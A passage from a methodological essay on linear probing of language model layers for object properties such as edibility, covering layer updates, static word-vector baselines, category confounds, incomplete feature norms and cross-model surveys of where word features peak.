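A probe on the stream after layer 7 may get most of its score from what layer 3 added. The formula has one term for each layer, but the sizes of these terms are not a reliable measure of each layer's contribution. Many different weight vectors can classify the objects about equally well, and each would divide the score among the layers differently.

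An early contribution can also remain intact in the stream but become a much smaller part of it as the stream's length grows with depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) studied arithmetic in three models and measured the stream's average length at five layers in each. Over those layers, the average length grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama.

One remedy is to probe the output of each attention and feed-forward part separately, as Bogdan did. Another is to probe the whole layer's update, uₗ = xₗ − xₗ₋₁, which is the difference between successive stream vectors. Both exclude what earlier layers left in the stream, so high accuracy shows that the layer itself wrote something related to the property.

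The layer may not have computed the property itself. Its update may just copy information from the stream that entered the layer, as the attention outputs in Bogdan's two-word texts may do.

An update can predict a property perfectly while making that property harder to read from the stream. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is +1 for edible objects and −1 for inedible ones, and a layer adds −0.5 times that coordinate. The update is −0.5 for edible objects and +0.5 for inedible ones, so a probe on the update is 100% accurate. But adding the update shrinks the gap between the classes in the stream from 2 to 1.

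The opposite can also happen. Suppose a coordinate equals p + z, where p is +1 for edible objects and −1 for inedible ones, and z is +3 or −3 with equal probability, regardless of edibility. Edible objects then have the values 4 and −2, inedible ones have 2 and −4, and no single threshold classifies more than 75% correctly. If a layer subtracts 3 from positive values and adds 3 to negative ones, it removes z and leaves p, so accuracy on the stream rises to 100%. But the layer's update is −z, so a probe on the update alone would score 50%, even though the update made edibility linearly separable.

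Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test of updates in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They gave models four-word sequences that followed one of several patterns, such as ABBA, and trained probes to identify the pattern from each layer's update. The training sequences used one vocabulary ("cat dog dog cat") and the test sequences another ("oil pig pig oil"), so a probe could not succeed by recognising words. Accuracy was highest for the updates of middle layers, where the identity of the words was also harder to predict. This is good evidence that those layers write information about the pattern, but a middle layer would produce the same result if it copied that information from an earlier layer.

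Measuring what a layer contributed requires comparing what was accessible before and after it. Conditional probing, a method from Hewitt and colleagues, can be adapted for this. They train one probe on a baseline vector and another on the baseline joined with the layer's vector, then subtract the first probe's performance from the second's. Their baseline was the input embedding. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information declines in later layers. With conditional probing, only the information already accessible in the input embedding declined, while the rest persisted into deeper layers. Named entities and sentiment showed no such difference.

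The fall in Bogdan's curve after layer 7 could have a similar explanation. The facts about apples that a linear probe can read from the input embedding might become harder to read in deeper layers, while anything the early layers made readable stays readable.

One layer's contribution could be measured as the gain in accuracy from joining its update to the stream entering the layer. This measure gives the right answer in both invented cases above. There is no gain when the layer shrinks the edible coordinate, because the entering stream already separates the classes, and accuracy rises from 75% to 100% when the layer removes the nuisance. But the joined vector has 6,144 coordinates, which makes overfitting to 250 objects even more of a problem.

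Even a clear gain would not show that the layer had learned to compute edibility, because untrained layers can also improve accuracy. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices. In one of their part-of-speech tests, accuracy was 91.3% at layer 0, 95.7% at the first random layer and 97.8% at the first trained one, so random weights produced about two-thirds of the rise. The random layers improved accuracy by mixing in information from neighbouring words. In "An apple", the only word next to "apple" is "An", so the effect might be much smaller for object properties. Repeating Bogdan's experiment with the trained input embeddings and randomised layers above them would show how much of the early rise depends on what those layers learned.

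## Control comparisons: word vectors, object categories and unlisted properties

A probe for "is edible" might detect something other than edibility, even if accuracy rises more through trained layers than through random ones. A table of word vectors, with no layers, might predict the label just as well from the object's name. The probe might also detect only whether an object is a food, and classify every food as edible. The labels may be a problem too, because they record only the properties people thought worth mentioning, and objects have many others. Bogdan's test of single objects included only one comparison that helps with these questions, the input embedding.

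### Input embeddings and static word vectors

If a probe can read a property from the input embedding, the model's layers did not have to compute it. In the self-published blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) ran a small test that shows how much a probe can read from the embedding alone. Leung trained logistic regression probes on Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, to distinguish texts with positive adjectives from texts with negative ones. The 144 training texts and 48 test texts all followed fixed templates, and the test texts used sentiment words that never occurred in training. Each text's vector was the average of its token vectors.

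Accuracy on the test texts was 100% at the input embedding and in almost all the layers, dipping to 96–98% in the deepest ones. The new words in the test did not make it hard, because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned one will usually classify the other correctly. By the usual rule, the model would represent sentiment most strongly at layer 0, before it has processed anything.

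Leung then made the label depend on two words. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative, which is the exclusive-or pattern from the earlier toy case. With 192 training texts and 64 test texts, accuracy started at 50% and changed as follows:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 59% | 64% | 56% | 73% | 88% | 97% | 98% | 100% |

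With 64 texts, the standard error near 50% is about six percentage points. The values at layers 1 to 3 are therefore hard to distinguish from chance, but the rise after layer 3 is clear.

The 50% at layer 0 follows from the method and gives no information about Gemma. An average of input embeddings only records which tokens occur in the text, and logistic regression cannot compute an exclusive-or from that. The probe's success by layer 8 is informative, because some earlier layer must have combined "not" with the adjective. Leung adds that the curve shows where this probe can read the combined sentiment, but does not identify the attention heads that combine it.

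Leung's selectivity of 0.73 for plain sentiment at layer 3 looks odd. With two equally common labels, random labels should give about 50% accuracy, so selectivity should not exceed about 0.50. The shuffled-label probe scored around 27% at that layer. The texts share templates and probably adjectives, so they are far from independent, and a single shuffle can give accuracy well away from chance. Averaging over many shuffles would fix this problem, which does not affect the contrast between the two curves.

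In Llama-3.2-3B, the curve for "is edible" started low and rose, though one might expect it to be flat because the property depends on one word, like plain sentiment. Bogdan's suggestion that input embeddings are structured more for syntax than for meaning fits poorly with Leung's result, although the model and property are different. The low start seems at least as likely to come from object names that the tokenizer splits, or from an SVM penalty that suits layer 0 badly.

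Static word vectors from a separate, simpler system provide a second baseline. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the group that defined usable information) used fastText vectors for this. From an expanded version of the Cambridge norms, they kept the 257 properties that at least 20 objects had. They trained a logistic regression for each property on 388 objects, with ten-fold cross-validation, using the fastText vectors and vectors from 15 language models of about 1 to 13 billion parameters.

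They report AUC and F1. With TP for the objects correctly classified as having the property, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The discussion of balanced accuracy used two invented probes that each classified about 88% of 300 objects correctly. Probe A found 36 of the 60 edible objects with 12 false alarms, for an F1 of 72/108 = 0.67. Probe B found 54 with 30 false alarms, for an F1 of 108/144 = 0.75. A probe that always answers "no" has an F1 of 0, while one that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the base rate. F1 can therefore be high without any skill when most objects have the property.

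The 2024 experiment took vectors from the language models' last layer in several ways. In the main one, the model received 24 examples, each made up of a description, an arrow and the word it described, followed by a new description and an arrow. The vector came from that last arrow, where the model is about to name the object. In a variant, the examples repeated a word on both sides of the arrow. In the simplest version, the model received only the object's name. The table gives average F1 and AUC, both as percentages, for three of the models.

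| Vector | Pythia 1.4B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, then arrow | 78.6 / 95.7 | 80.4 / 96.4 | 80.7 / 96.6 |
| Word, then arrow | 66.6 / 93.7 | 79.9 / 96.9 | 79.3 / 96.7 |
| Word alone | 63.6 / 90.5 | 73.9 / 94.8 | 76.7 / 95.5 |
| fastText (no language model) | 76.3 / 95.1 | 76.3 / 95.1 | 76.3 / 95.1 |

With descriptions, all 15 models beat fastText, by 2 to 5 points of F1 and at most 1.5 points of AUC. With the word alone, which is the closest input to "An apple", 14 of the 15 had a lower F1 than fastText, and only Llama 2 13B was slightly ahead. So a large language model's activations are not always a better source of object properties than static word vectors.

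This is not quite a fair test of Bogdan's peak, because Xu and colleagues used the last layer and he found the highest accuracy much earlier. FastText vectors also have only 300 coordinates, against thousands in most of these models, so a classifier with about 350 training objects is less likely to overfit them. A bare word is also an unusual text for a language model. But adding a fastText baseline to his experiment would take almost no work, because it needs just one SVM per property and fold. The baseline would be a horizontal line on the plot. If the curve at layers 2–7 only just reached that line, the early layers would have made accessible roughly what a much simpler method learns from which words occur together.

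In the table, placing the word before an arrow gave a lower F1 than the description in all 15 models, but a higher AUC in nine of them. For those nine, the choice of metric determines which vector ranks higher, because F1 depends on the classification threshold and AUC does not.

Static word vectors already predict edibility well. In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) trained classifiers on word2vec vectors with labels taken directly from the Cambridge norms. Logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.88 for "is edible", but only 0.17 for "is heavy" and 0.13 for "is red". A good score for "is edible" at some layer of Llama is therefore unremarkable without a comparison to word2vec on the same objects, while a good score for "is heavy" would be more interesting.

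### Properties that follow categories

Most things with wheels are vehicles, so a probe for "has wheels" that has only learned to distinguish vehicles from food, animals and plants will still classify most objects correctly. It will be wrong about exceptions such as sledges, ships and wheelbarrows, but if the test contains few of them, these mistakes will barely lower its accuracy.

The same is true of edibility, perhaps more so. In an invented example, 60 of 300 objects are edible, and 56 of them belong to a food category that also has four inedible members. A rule that labels every food edible and everything else inedible would make eight mistakes and score 97%. A probe could follow that rule at every layer, and the curve would then show where the model makes the food category, rather than edibility, linearly accessible. If edibility is more or less the category of food, then "is edible"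 and "is a fruit or vegetable or snack" describe what the probe detects equally well, and the experiment could not distinguish between them.

Sommerauer and Fokkens designed their main test around this problem. They first found objects that definitely lacked a property. They inferred some of these from the object's category, since a food almost certainly has no wheels, and checked them by hand. The resulting negative examples were reliable but very easy, because the things without wheels were mostly food, animals and plants.

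The researchers therefore collected harder cases. They averaged the word2vec vectors of the objects that had a property and looked for words near that average or near a few hand-picked words such as "car", "sledge" and "ship". Crowd workers then judged whether the property applied to each word, answering "yes", "mostly", "possibly" or "no". The researchers counted "yes" and "mostly" as positives and "no" as negatives, and dropped the "possibly" cases.

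They also compared the classifiers with a baseline that uses only overall similarity. It takes the average vector of the positive training words and labels the *n* words closest to it as positive. They tried values of *n* from 100 to 1,000 and reported the best result for each property, which favours the baseline. If a classifier succeeds where the baseline fails, it presumably detects something more specific in the vectors than a cluster of similar words.

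The table shows F1 scores from the full sets, with the classifiers tested on one word at a time. The column for always answering "yes" is not in the paper but can be calculated from its counts.

| Property | Words with / without it | Always "yes" | Overall similarity | Logistic regression | Neural network (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96, 0.95 |
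| is dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88, 0.87 |
| is used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| is black | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| is red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54, 0.52 |
| is yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64, 0.64 |

Similarity to the average wheeled thing is nearly enough to tell which objects have wheels. The classifiers do slightly better. Encouragingly, they correctly classified a sled and a skidoo as having no wheels and a unicycle, a train and an ambulance as having them, while the similarity method got these five wrong.

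For danger and cooking, overall similarity is a weak baseline because it scores below a constant "yes". Sommerauer and Fokkens interpret the classifiers' large leads over it as much stronger evidence, but a fairer comparison is with the constant, which logistic regression beats by 0.11 for danger and 0.16 for cooking. These gains are still real, and individual cases again support them. The classifiers labelled a rhinoceros as dangerous and a giraffe and a zebra as safe, and the neural network correctly labelled an imitation pistol as not dangerous.

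Red and yellow were hard for every method, as the researchers had predicted. Text rarely mentions an object's colour if the colour makes no difference to what people do with it. Black scored higher, which the researchers attribute to the choice of examples, since many of the black things were animals. "Made of wood" had the same problem with its negative examples, many of which were animals and food, and logistic regression scored 0.84 against 0.14 for overall similarity.

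The wood result is awkward for their method because a large gap between the classifier and overall similarity was supposed to show that the classifier had found the property, yet here they think it mostly found categories. Overall similarity can detect only one cluster, while a classifier can combine clusters or learn a rule such as "neither an animal nor a food". For example, the things used in cooking are foods and utensils, and their average lies between the two groups, close to neither. A classifier that has learned "food or utensil" would do very well without using any more specific information about cooking.

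They checked some properties on smaller sets containing only the crowd-judged words, which are more evenly spread over categories. For danger, logistic regression fell from 0.88 to 0.86 and the similarity method rose from 0.58 to 0.61, so the easy negatives were not responsible for most of the result on danger. There weren't enough crowd judgements to repeat this for cooking or the colours.

A more direct control would train the same SVM with only each object's category as input, such as fruit, mammal or tool, and plot its accuracy as another horizontal line. Only the part of the curve above that line would need an explanation beyond categories. The result would depend on how finely the categories are divided, and with one object per category the classifier would have nothing to learn from, so two or three levels of division are worth trying.

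Researchers can also choose objects so that category doesn't predict the property. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual test of what language models know about concepts, pairs each concept that has a property with others that lack it. Some of those come from the same broad category, some share many other properties with the concept, and some often occur in the same contexts. For "is edible" and an apple, these might be an acorn, a red rubber ball and a fruit bowl, respectively (these are not the dataset's examples). The fruit bowl is useful because word vectors depend heavily on context, and "bowl" often occurs near words for food.

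The best evidence that language models represent more than categories comes from comparisons within one category. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, the successor to the 2024 study, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used human ratings for 52 category-feature pairs, such as animals rated for speed. Every item in that example is an animal, so knowing that cheetahs are animals doesn't help rank them by speed.

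The study derived a direction for each combination of category and property from two extreme cases, rather than training a probe on many examples. It gave Llama 3 70B these cases as demonstrations, such as a whale and an ant for the size of animals, and then asked for a rating of each item. Subtracting the vector for the lowest case from the vector for the highest gave the direction, and an item's position along it was its predicted rating. Across the 52 combinations, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.82, and the correlation was above 0.5 in 48 of them. Removing the two extreme cases lowered the median only to 0.80. For most combinations, the model's vectors also did better than GloVe, the best of the static word vectors for this task.

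This result may not carry over to "An apple" in a small model, because the model tested was over 20 times as large as Llama-3.2-3B and the demonstrations in effect told it which feature to rate. The vectors came from the second-to-last layer only, so there is no layer-by-layer curve to compare. The result does show that a language model's activations can contain graded facts about objects that no category label would provide.

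Colour was also the weak point in a separate test, in which people chose the odd one out of three objects. Predictions from the model's vectors failed most often when the human choice depended on colour. The 2024 study also found lower scores for visual properties than for categories and general knowledge. If an average over 20 properties includes several colours, they may lower it at every layer.

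Words with two meanings, such as "chicken" and "rabbit", which can each name an animal or a food, are a harder test of category. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained classifiers on words with only one of these meanings and tested them on a set that included words with both. They expected the classifiers to find both properties in the vector of a word with both meanings. Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.88 for "is an animal". For "is food", it had an F1 of 0.36, and overall similarity scored zero.

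The food test had 37 positive words. If the classifier raised no false alarms, an F1 of 0.36 means that it recognised only 8 of them. Inspection showed that it had classified each word by its dominant meaning, so a word that mainly names an animal counted as an animal, not as food. A probe that had learned edibility in general should classify both a chicken and a loaf of bread as food. This one seems to have learned what is common to food words that don't also name animals. Word2vec has only one vector for both meanings, though, and a language model could do better with a sentence that makes the meaning clear.

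### Properties that nobody listed

The Cambridge norms describe a falcon as a bird but not as an animal. Converting the norms directly into ones and zeros therefore labels a falcon as not an animal. The probe is then trained on a false label, and its correct answers are counted as errors. Sommerauer and Fokkens use this example to explain why they verify negatives.

The lists for *turtle* in Devereux and colleagues' paper show that such labels can depend on one person's answer. Ten of the 30 people wrote that a turtle is an animal, so the turtle gets a 1 for that property, while the falcon gets a 0. Three wrote that it eats. Two mentioned its head, both saying that it is small, and two is the minimum for a 1. If only one person had mentioned it, that label would have been 0, as it is for "is cold-blooded".

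Breathing is the most extreme case. According to *COMPS* (2022), an English test of property knowledge that draws on the same norms, people listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals. A probe that detected breathing perfectly would be marked wrong on the other 146.

If people forgot properties at random, the labels would be noisy in the same way at every layer, so the peak would stay in the same place on average but become harder to see. Suppose 100 of 300 objects have a property, and people failed to list it for a random 30 of those 100. At layer 5, a probe recognises 90 of the 100 with no false alarms, and at layer 12 it recognises 80.

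| | Layer 5 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by the true labels | 290 | 280 |
| Agreement on the 200 objects without the property | 200 | 200 |
| Agreement on the 70 listed objects | 63 | 56 |
| Agreement on the 30 unlisted objects | 3 | 6 |
| Correct by the norms | 266 | 262 |

The difference between the layers shrinks from ten objects to four. On the unlisted objects, the worse probe scores higher because it happens to miss properties that are also missing from the labels.

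People listing an object's properties mention what is typical or distinctive, so their omissions are not random. For example, they list a long neck for a giraffe but usually not for a duck. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn which properties people consider worth mentioning, and there is no reason for that information to peak at the same layer as the property itself. For edibility, the doubtful cases are probably animals and plants that people can eat but don't think of as food. A probe that classifies all of them as inedible could agree with the norms very well.

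*COMPS* took its labels from a version of the Cambridge norms that researchers had extended by hand to fill in missing properties, covering 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. The 2024 study by Xu and colleagues used the same extension, so missing labels affect its F1 scores less than those Sommerauer and Fokkens got from the original norms. The two studies also differ in other ways, including their choice of properties, so their scores are not comparable.

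In *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) used language models to check properties that people hadn't listed. Fifty people first listed properties for the 786 concepts. The researchers merged phrases that meant almost the same thing and kept a random sample of about 8,200 properties, giving about 6.4 million concept-property pairs. For every pair that nobody had listed, they asked a language model called Flan-T5 XXL whether the property was true of the concept. It output "true" for 534,010 pairs, which GPT-4o then checked.

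Expanding the norms raised the average number of properties per concept from about 20 to about 700. The share of properties that belonged to only one concept fell from 78% to 5%. The researchers give "has a long neck" as an example. Few people list it for anything but giraffes and swans, but when asked, most agree that it is true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello.

People's judgements of similarity support the expanded norms. Suresh and colleagues picked 1,424 cases in which the two versions of the norms disagreed about which of two objects was more like a third. The majority of 31 students agreed with the expanded version in 86% of these cases, while FastText word vectors matched the majority's choice in 60%. The cases were the ones where the versions differed most, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary pairs, but it suggests that most of the added structure is real.

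Many of the individual labels could still be wrong. The researchers tested the models on 6,122 pairs about which all the human judges had agreed, and report a d′ above 3. d′ is the z-score of the share of true pairs accepted minus the z-score of the share of false pairs accepted. A d′ of 3 could mean that the models accept 93% of the true pairs and 7% of the false ones, or 80% and 1.5%. Most of the 8,200 properties are false of any given concept, so accepting 7% of the false pairs would add roughly 500 false properties to each concept, and accepting 1.5% would add a little over 100. Either would be a large share of a concept's 700 properties.

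The second check also seems to have removed very little. Before GPT-4o checked them, there were 534,010 pairs, or 679 per concept, and adding the 20 or so that people had listed already gives about 700. The test also left out the pairs on which the human judges disagreed, about 40% of those they rated, and the models would presumably do worst on those.

Labels from a language model create a further problem for probing. If Flan-T5 and Llama make the same mistakes about objects because they learned from similar text, a probe on Llama can match the labels even where both models are wrong. A test of 20 properties on 300 objects can avoid this risk by using human labels. It requires answers to 6,000 questions, fewer than the 10,545 pairs for which Suresh and colleagues collected at least five human judgements each.

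Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, showed 100 people drawings of each of 260 objects and asked for its name, its category and three features. Having more people per object makes the counts more reliable, but asking for only three features gives people even more reason to mention only what stands out, so these norms do not fix the missing labels. They are useful for probing because they include a separate question about category, which no earlier norms had asked systematically alongside the name and features. The answers could provide labels for a category baseline and a measure of how far people agree on them.

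### Training on some categories and testing on others

Ordinary cross-validation puts apples in the training set and pears in the test set, so the probe can succeed because pears resemble apples. A stricter test trains the probe on some object categories and tests it on others, where resemblance to the training objects helps much less.

Bogdan did something like this in Experiment 2C, which tested whether an animal would eat a food. Each text paired a plant or meat food with a herbivore or carnivore, as in "A leaf and a deer". He trained the SVM on the texts with herbivores and tested it on those with carnivores, then did the reverse. He also ran the procedure with the animal first and averaged the two accuracies.

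This split is unusually hard because every food's label reverses between training and test. Leaves, for example, are right for all the herbivores in training but wrong for all the carnivores in the test. An SVM that had learned only "plants are food" would get every test text wrong. Bogdan therefore first standardised the activations with respect to each food.

A simplified model shows why that was necessary. Let f be +1 for a plant and −1 for meat, and let a be +1 for a herbivore and −1 for a carnivore. The animal eats the food if the two signs match, so the correct label is fa. Suppose the activations are

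x = f·u + a·v + fa·m,

where u, v and m are directions at right angles that represent the type of food, the type of animal and the match between them. In the herbivore texts a = 1, so x = v + f(u + m). The SVM can't separate the food from the match, because the two always change together, and it learns the direction u + m. For a carnivore, the score in that direction is f(‖u‖² − ‖m‖²), while the correct label is −f. If the model represents the food more strongly than the match, which seems likely, every prediction is wrong.

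Subtracting each food's average activations, taken over texts with both types of animal, removes f·u and leaves a·v + fa·m. The SVM trained on herbivores then learns the direction m. For carnivores, its score is −f‖m‖², which has the correct sign. The averages use the test texts but not their labels.

Accuracy at layer 10 is therefore good evidence that the activations contain information about the pair that isn't in either word alone, and that this information works in the same direction for both types of animal. But the probe may be detecting a general signal for related words rather than eating, since deer and leaves appear together in many kinds of text, as do lions and meat. Pairs such as "beef and a cow" would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the words are closely related but cows don't eat beef. If the probe classifies such pairs as positive, it has probably learned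 relatedness, which Experiment 2B already tested.

An equivalent test for "is edible" needs categories that contain both edible and inedible things. Fruit is of no use, since nearly all the fruit in the norms will be edible, and neither are tools. Broader groups would work better:

| Category | Edible | Inedible |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | cabbage, carrot | ivy, buttercup |
| Sea creatures | salmon, lobster | starfish, seahorse |
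| Manufactured goods | bread, cake | soap, candle |

The procedure could go as follows.

1. Choose about five such categories, with 30 edible and 30 inedible objects in each. This makes 300 objects, as in the original experiment, and the category alone says nothing about the label.
2. Ask people directly whether each object is edible, and drop the ones they find doubtful. Some people do eat starfish, for example.
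3. At each layer, subtract the average activations of each category, without using the labels. This does for categories what Bogdan's standardisation did for foods.
4. Train the SVM on four categories and test it on the fifth. Repeat until each has been the test category once.
5. Use AUC within each test category, because the right threshold may be different for plants and for manufactured goods.
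6. Run fastText vectors through the same steps, and repeat everything with the labels shuffled within each category.
7. Plot the result against depth, next to the curve from ordinary cross-validation on the same objects.

A probe that had only learned to recognise typical foods would have trouble on this test, because it has to score "salmon" above "starfish" after training that included no sea creatures. If AUC were well above 0.5 and still highest in layers 2–7, it would be much more reasonable to say that edibility itself is most accessible in those layers. If the ordinary curve peaked early and the curve from this test peaked later or stayed flat, the early peak would mostly reflect the categories that edible things belong to.

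FastText might pass this test too. The names of edible things in every category appear near words like "cook", "taste" and "recipe", so a static vector could contain a direction for edibility that works for both salmon and cabbage. The claim that Llama represents edibility would still stand, but it would be harder to tell what its layers contribute.

The main practical difficulty is that there are only five categories. The AUC for each would be computed from 60 objects, and the five results could easily vary a good deal. Their average would measure how well the probe transfers among those five categories, but it would be much weaker evidence about categories in general. Adding objects to each category would not fix this, and it is hard to think of ten broad categories in which half the objects are edible.

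Poor transfer between categories would also be ambiguous, because the model might represent "edible plant" and "edible animal" in different directions, each of which a probe trained on that category could detect. One could check by training and testing a probe within each category. If those probes worked but transfer failed, the model would be representing "is edible", which the norms list as one property, as several.

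## Surveys across models, properties and ways of presenting a word

A peak in layers 2–7 would be more informative if it also appeared in other models, for other properties and with texts other than "An apple". Studies of single words in other models have mostly found that the last few layers are poor for reading a word's features. Their results differ on which layers are best, and much of the difference seems to come from how each study presented the words and scored its probes.

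### Fifty-eight word features in ten models

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, ran the broadest of these surveys. They probed ten models for 58 features of English words from a database that combines dozens of behavioural studies. About half of the features are average human ratings, such as how pleasant a word is or how strongly people experience what it names through taste. Others are measures of how often a word occurs or how quickly people recognise it. The taste rating is the closest to "is edible", but it is a score from 0 to 5, not a yes or no.

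Five of the models are decoders like Llama, in which a token can use only the tokens before it. They have 14 to 32 billion parameters. The other five are encoders like BERT, in which a token can use the words on both sides, and they have 304 to 570 million. Tikhomirova and Wulff chose 9,966 words, about half of them nouns, and presented each word in three ways:

- alone, with no other text;
- in the template "What is the meaning of the word [word]?";
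- in 50 sentences drawn at random from a large collection of text, with the 50 resulting vectors averaged.

If a word had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors, as Bogdan did in his preprint. For each feature, model, layer and presentation, they trained ridge regressions on random samples of 4,000 words, with five-fold cross-validation and ten repetitions. Their basic score was

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

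where yᵢ is a word's true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average value. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. They then repeated the procedure with shuffled values and subtracted the shuffled R² from the real one to get selectivity.

Context improved the scores for all 58 features. The median gain over lone words was 0.112 in selectivity and 0.106 in plain R², and the 50 sentences worked better than the template. Context also flattened the curves, with layers across much of a network reaching 80–90% of the best layer's selectivity. Lone words gave sharper, later peaks.

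Some of the gain from the 50 sentences may come from the sentences themselves. Text that mentions bananas often mentions eating too, and attention can copy that information to the position of "banana". In *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings*, Li, Bouraoui and colleagues (2020) trained linear SVMs for 395 properties from the Cambridge norms, using BERT's last-layer vectors averaged over up to 500 Wikipedia sentences per noun. When they replaced the noun with a blank, so that the vector could contain only information from the rest of the sentence, mean average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 100) fell only slightly, from 60.8 to 59.3.

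The template is the same for every word, so it can't help in this way, but it still gave better results than words presented alone. Part of the gain must therefore have another cause, perhaps that models process a word more normally inside a sentence.

The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any feature in any model. In the decoders, only 0.86% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the model. Models otherwise differed a good deal, and not only between encoders and decoders. Selectivity in Qwen3-32B had sharp peaks in the middle layers and dropped steeply on both sides, while the encoder RoBERTa-Large had a broad curve.

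The models agreed better on the order in which features became accessible. Word frequency was accessible early, and pleasantness and concreteness (how directly people can sense a thing) came later. Tikhomirova and Wulff ordered the features by the centre of each one's curve and compared the orders between models. With the 50-sentence vectors, the rank correlation was above 0.30 for every pair of models and passed 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. A correlation of 0.30 is modest, and the 58 features overlap heavily, since ten of them measure word frequency. But the agreement remained when they left out frequency and the related measures of how varied a word's contexts are. This supports Bogdan's general idea that different kinds of information become accessible at different depths, although none of the features is a property like "has wheels".

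### Late peaks for lone words

The result for lone words is harder to reconcile with Bogdan's, where accuracy for texts like "An apple", which is nearly a lone word, peaked in the first quarter of Llama-3.2-3B's layers. The two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain the discrepancy.

The decoders in the survey are at least four times as large as Llama-3.2-3B. Size can move a peak, but there is little evidence about the direction. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* found that the layer where probes best detected whether a model was being tested was late in small models and early in large ones. If object properties followed the same pattern, larger models would have earlier peaks, which is the opposite of the difference to be explained. The survey's encoders are smaller than Llama-3.2-3B, but their attention also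 works differently, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

The article in "An apple" could have a large effect. Without it, the word is the first token in its text unless the tokenizer adds a start marker. Attention at the first position can only return a transformed copy of the word's own vector, so heads cannot add information from neighbouring words as they normally would. But Bogdan found that the article improved accuracy by only 1–2%, so it is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. A gain concentrated in the early layers could still move the peak.

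Graded labels may also need more processing than yes/no labels. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) tested this with human concreteness ratings, using linear probes on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The probes separated very abstract from very concrete words with high accuracy even in shallow layers. Three finer distinctions were harder. Of these, separating words near the middle of the scale was the easiest, and separating words near the abstract end was the hardest.

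Yes/no labels are not enough to produce a peak as early as Bogdan's. Across the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, the accuracy of two-class classifiers rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and declined after that. The labels may still contribute, because separating apples from hammers resembles the extreme contrast, while a regression on taste ratings also has to rank bread above water, which may depend on later layers.

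The number of training words is probably at least as important. Bogdan trained each SVM on 250 objects, while each regression in the survey was trained on 3,200 words. Under the formula given earlier for a classifier built from estimated class centres, this difference alone could reverse the order of two layers. This could happen if, for example, layer 12 separated the classes better than layer 5 but also contained more unrelated variation.

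| | Distance between centres | Effective dimensions | Accuracy with 250 training objects | Accuracy with 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 4.0 | 300 | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Layer 12 | 4.4 | 1,500 | 92.9% | 98.2% |

With 250 objects, estimating the centres over 1,500 dimensions adds so much error that layer 12 does worse, but with 3,200 objects most of that error disappears and layer 12 does better. One could test whether this happens in practice, without collecting new data, by rerunning the survey's probes on random subsets of 250 words and checking whether the best layers move earlier. Converting the taste ratings to yes/no labels and keeping the same activations would test the effect of graded labels.

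### Word identity, inflection and concreteness

Early studies of BERT suggested that each kind of information has its own depth in the model, but more recent work on a wider range of models has found a less orderly pattern. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), one of the early studies, found that the regions responsible for parts of speech, sentence structure, named entities, semantic roles and coreference appeared in that order.

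In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) probed 25 models, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. They tested for a word's identity and its inflection (its grammatical form, such as singular or plural). Linear probes identified the word well in early layers and less well in deeper ones, but they could identify its inflection throughout the model.

The fading of word identity seems to support the fall in Bogdan's curve, since a noun's properties depend on which noun it is. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, partly because of inflection.

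Identifying a word requires telling thousands of words apart, which takes many directions in the activations, while detecting edibility may take only one. The probe also cannot succeed by recognising individual nouns, because the objects in each test fold are new to it. In both respects edibility is more like inflection, which many words share, and the curve for inflection hardly falls.

Two studies of almost the same property, concreteness, found different trends in later layers. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) used nouns in 25,000 Wikipedia sentences and four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. It distinguished a noun's fixed concreteness rating from its concreteness in a particular sentence, which can be lower when the use is figurative. In the last layer of Qwen3-8B, the vectors' correlation was 0.98 with the fixed rating and 0.90 with the contextual score.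 In Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 0.98 and 0.92. The contextual correlation rose in the later layers of all four models, most clearly in Gemma-2-9B, whereas accuracy fell in the later layers in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 experiment.

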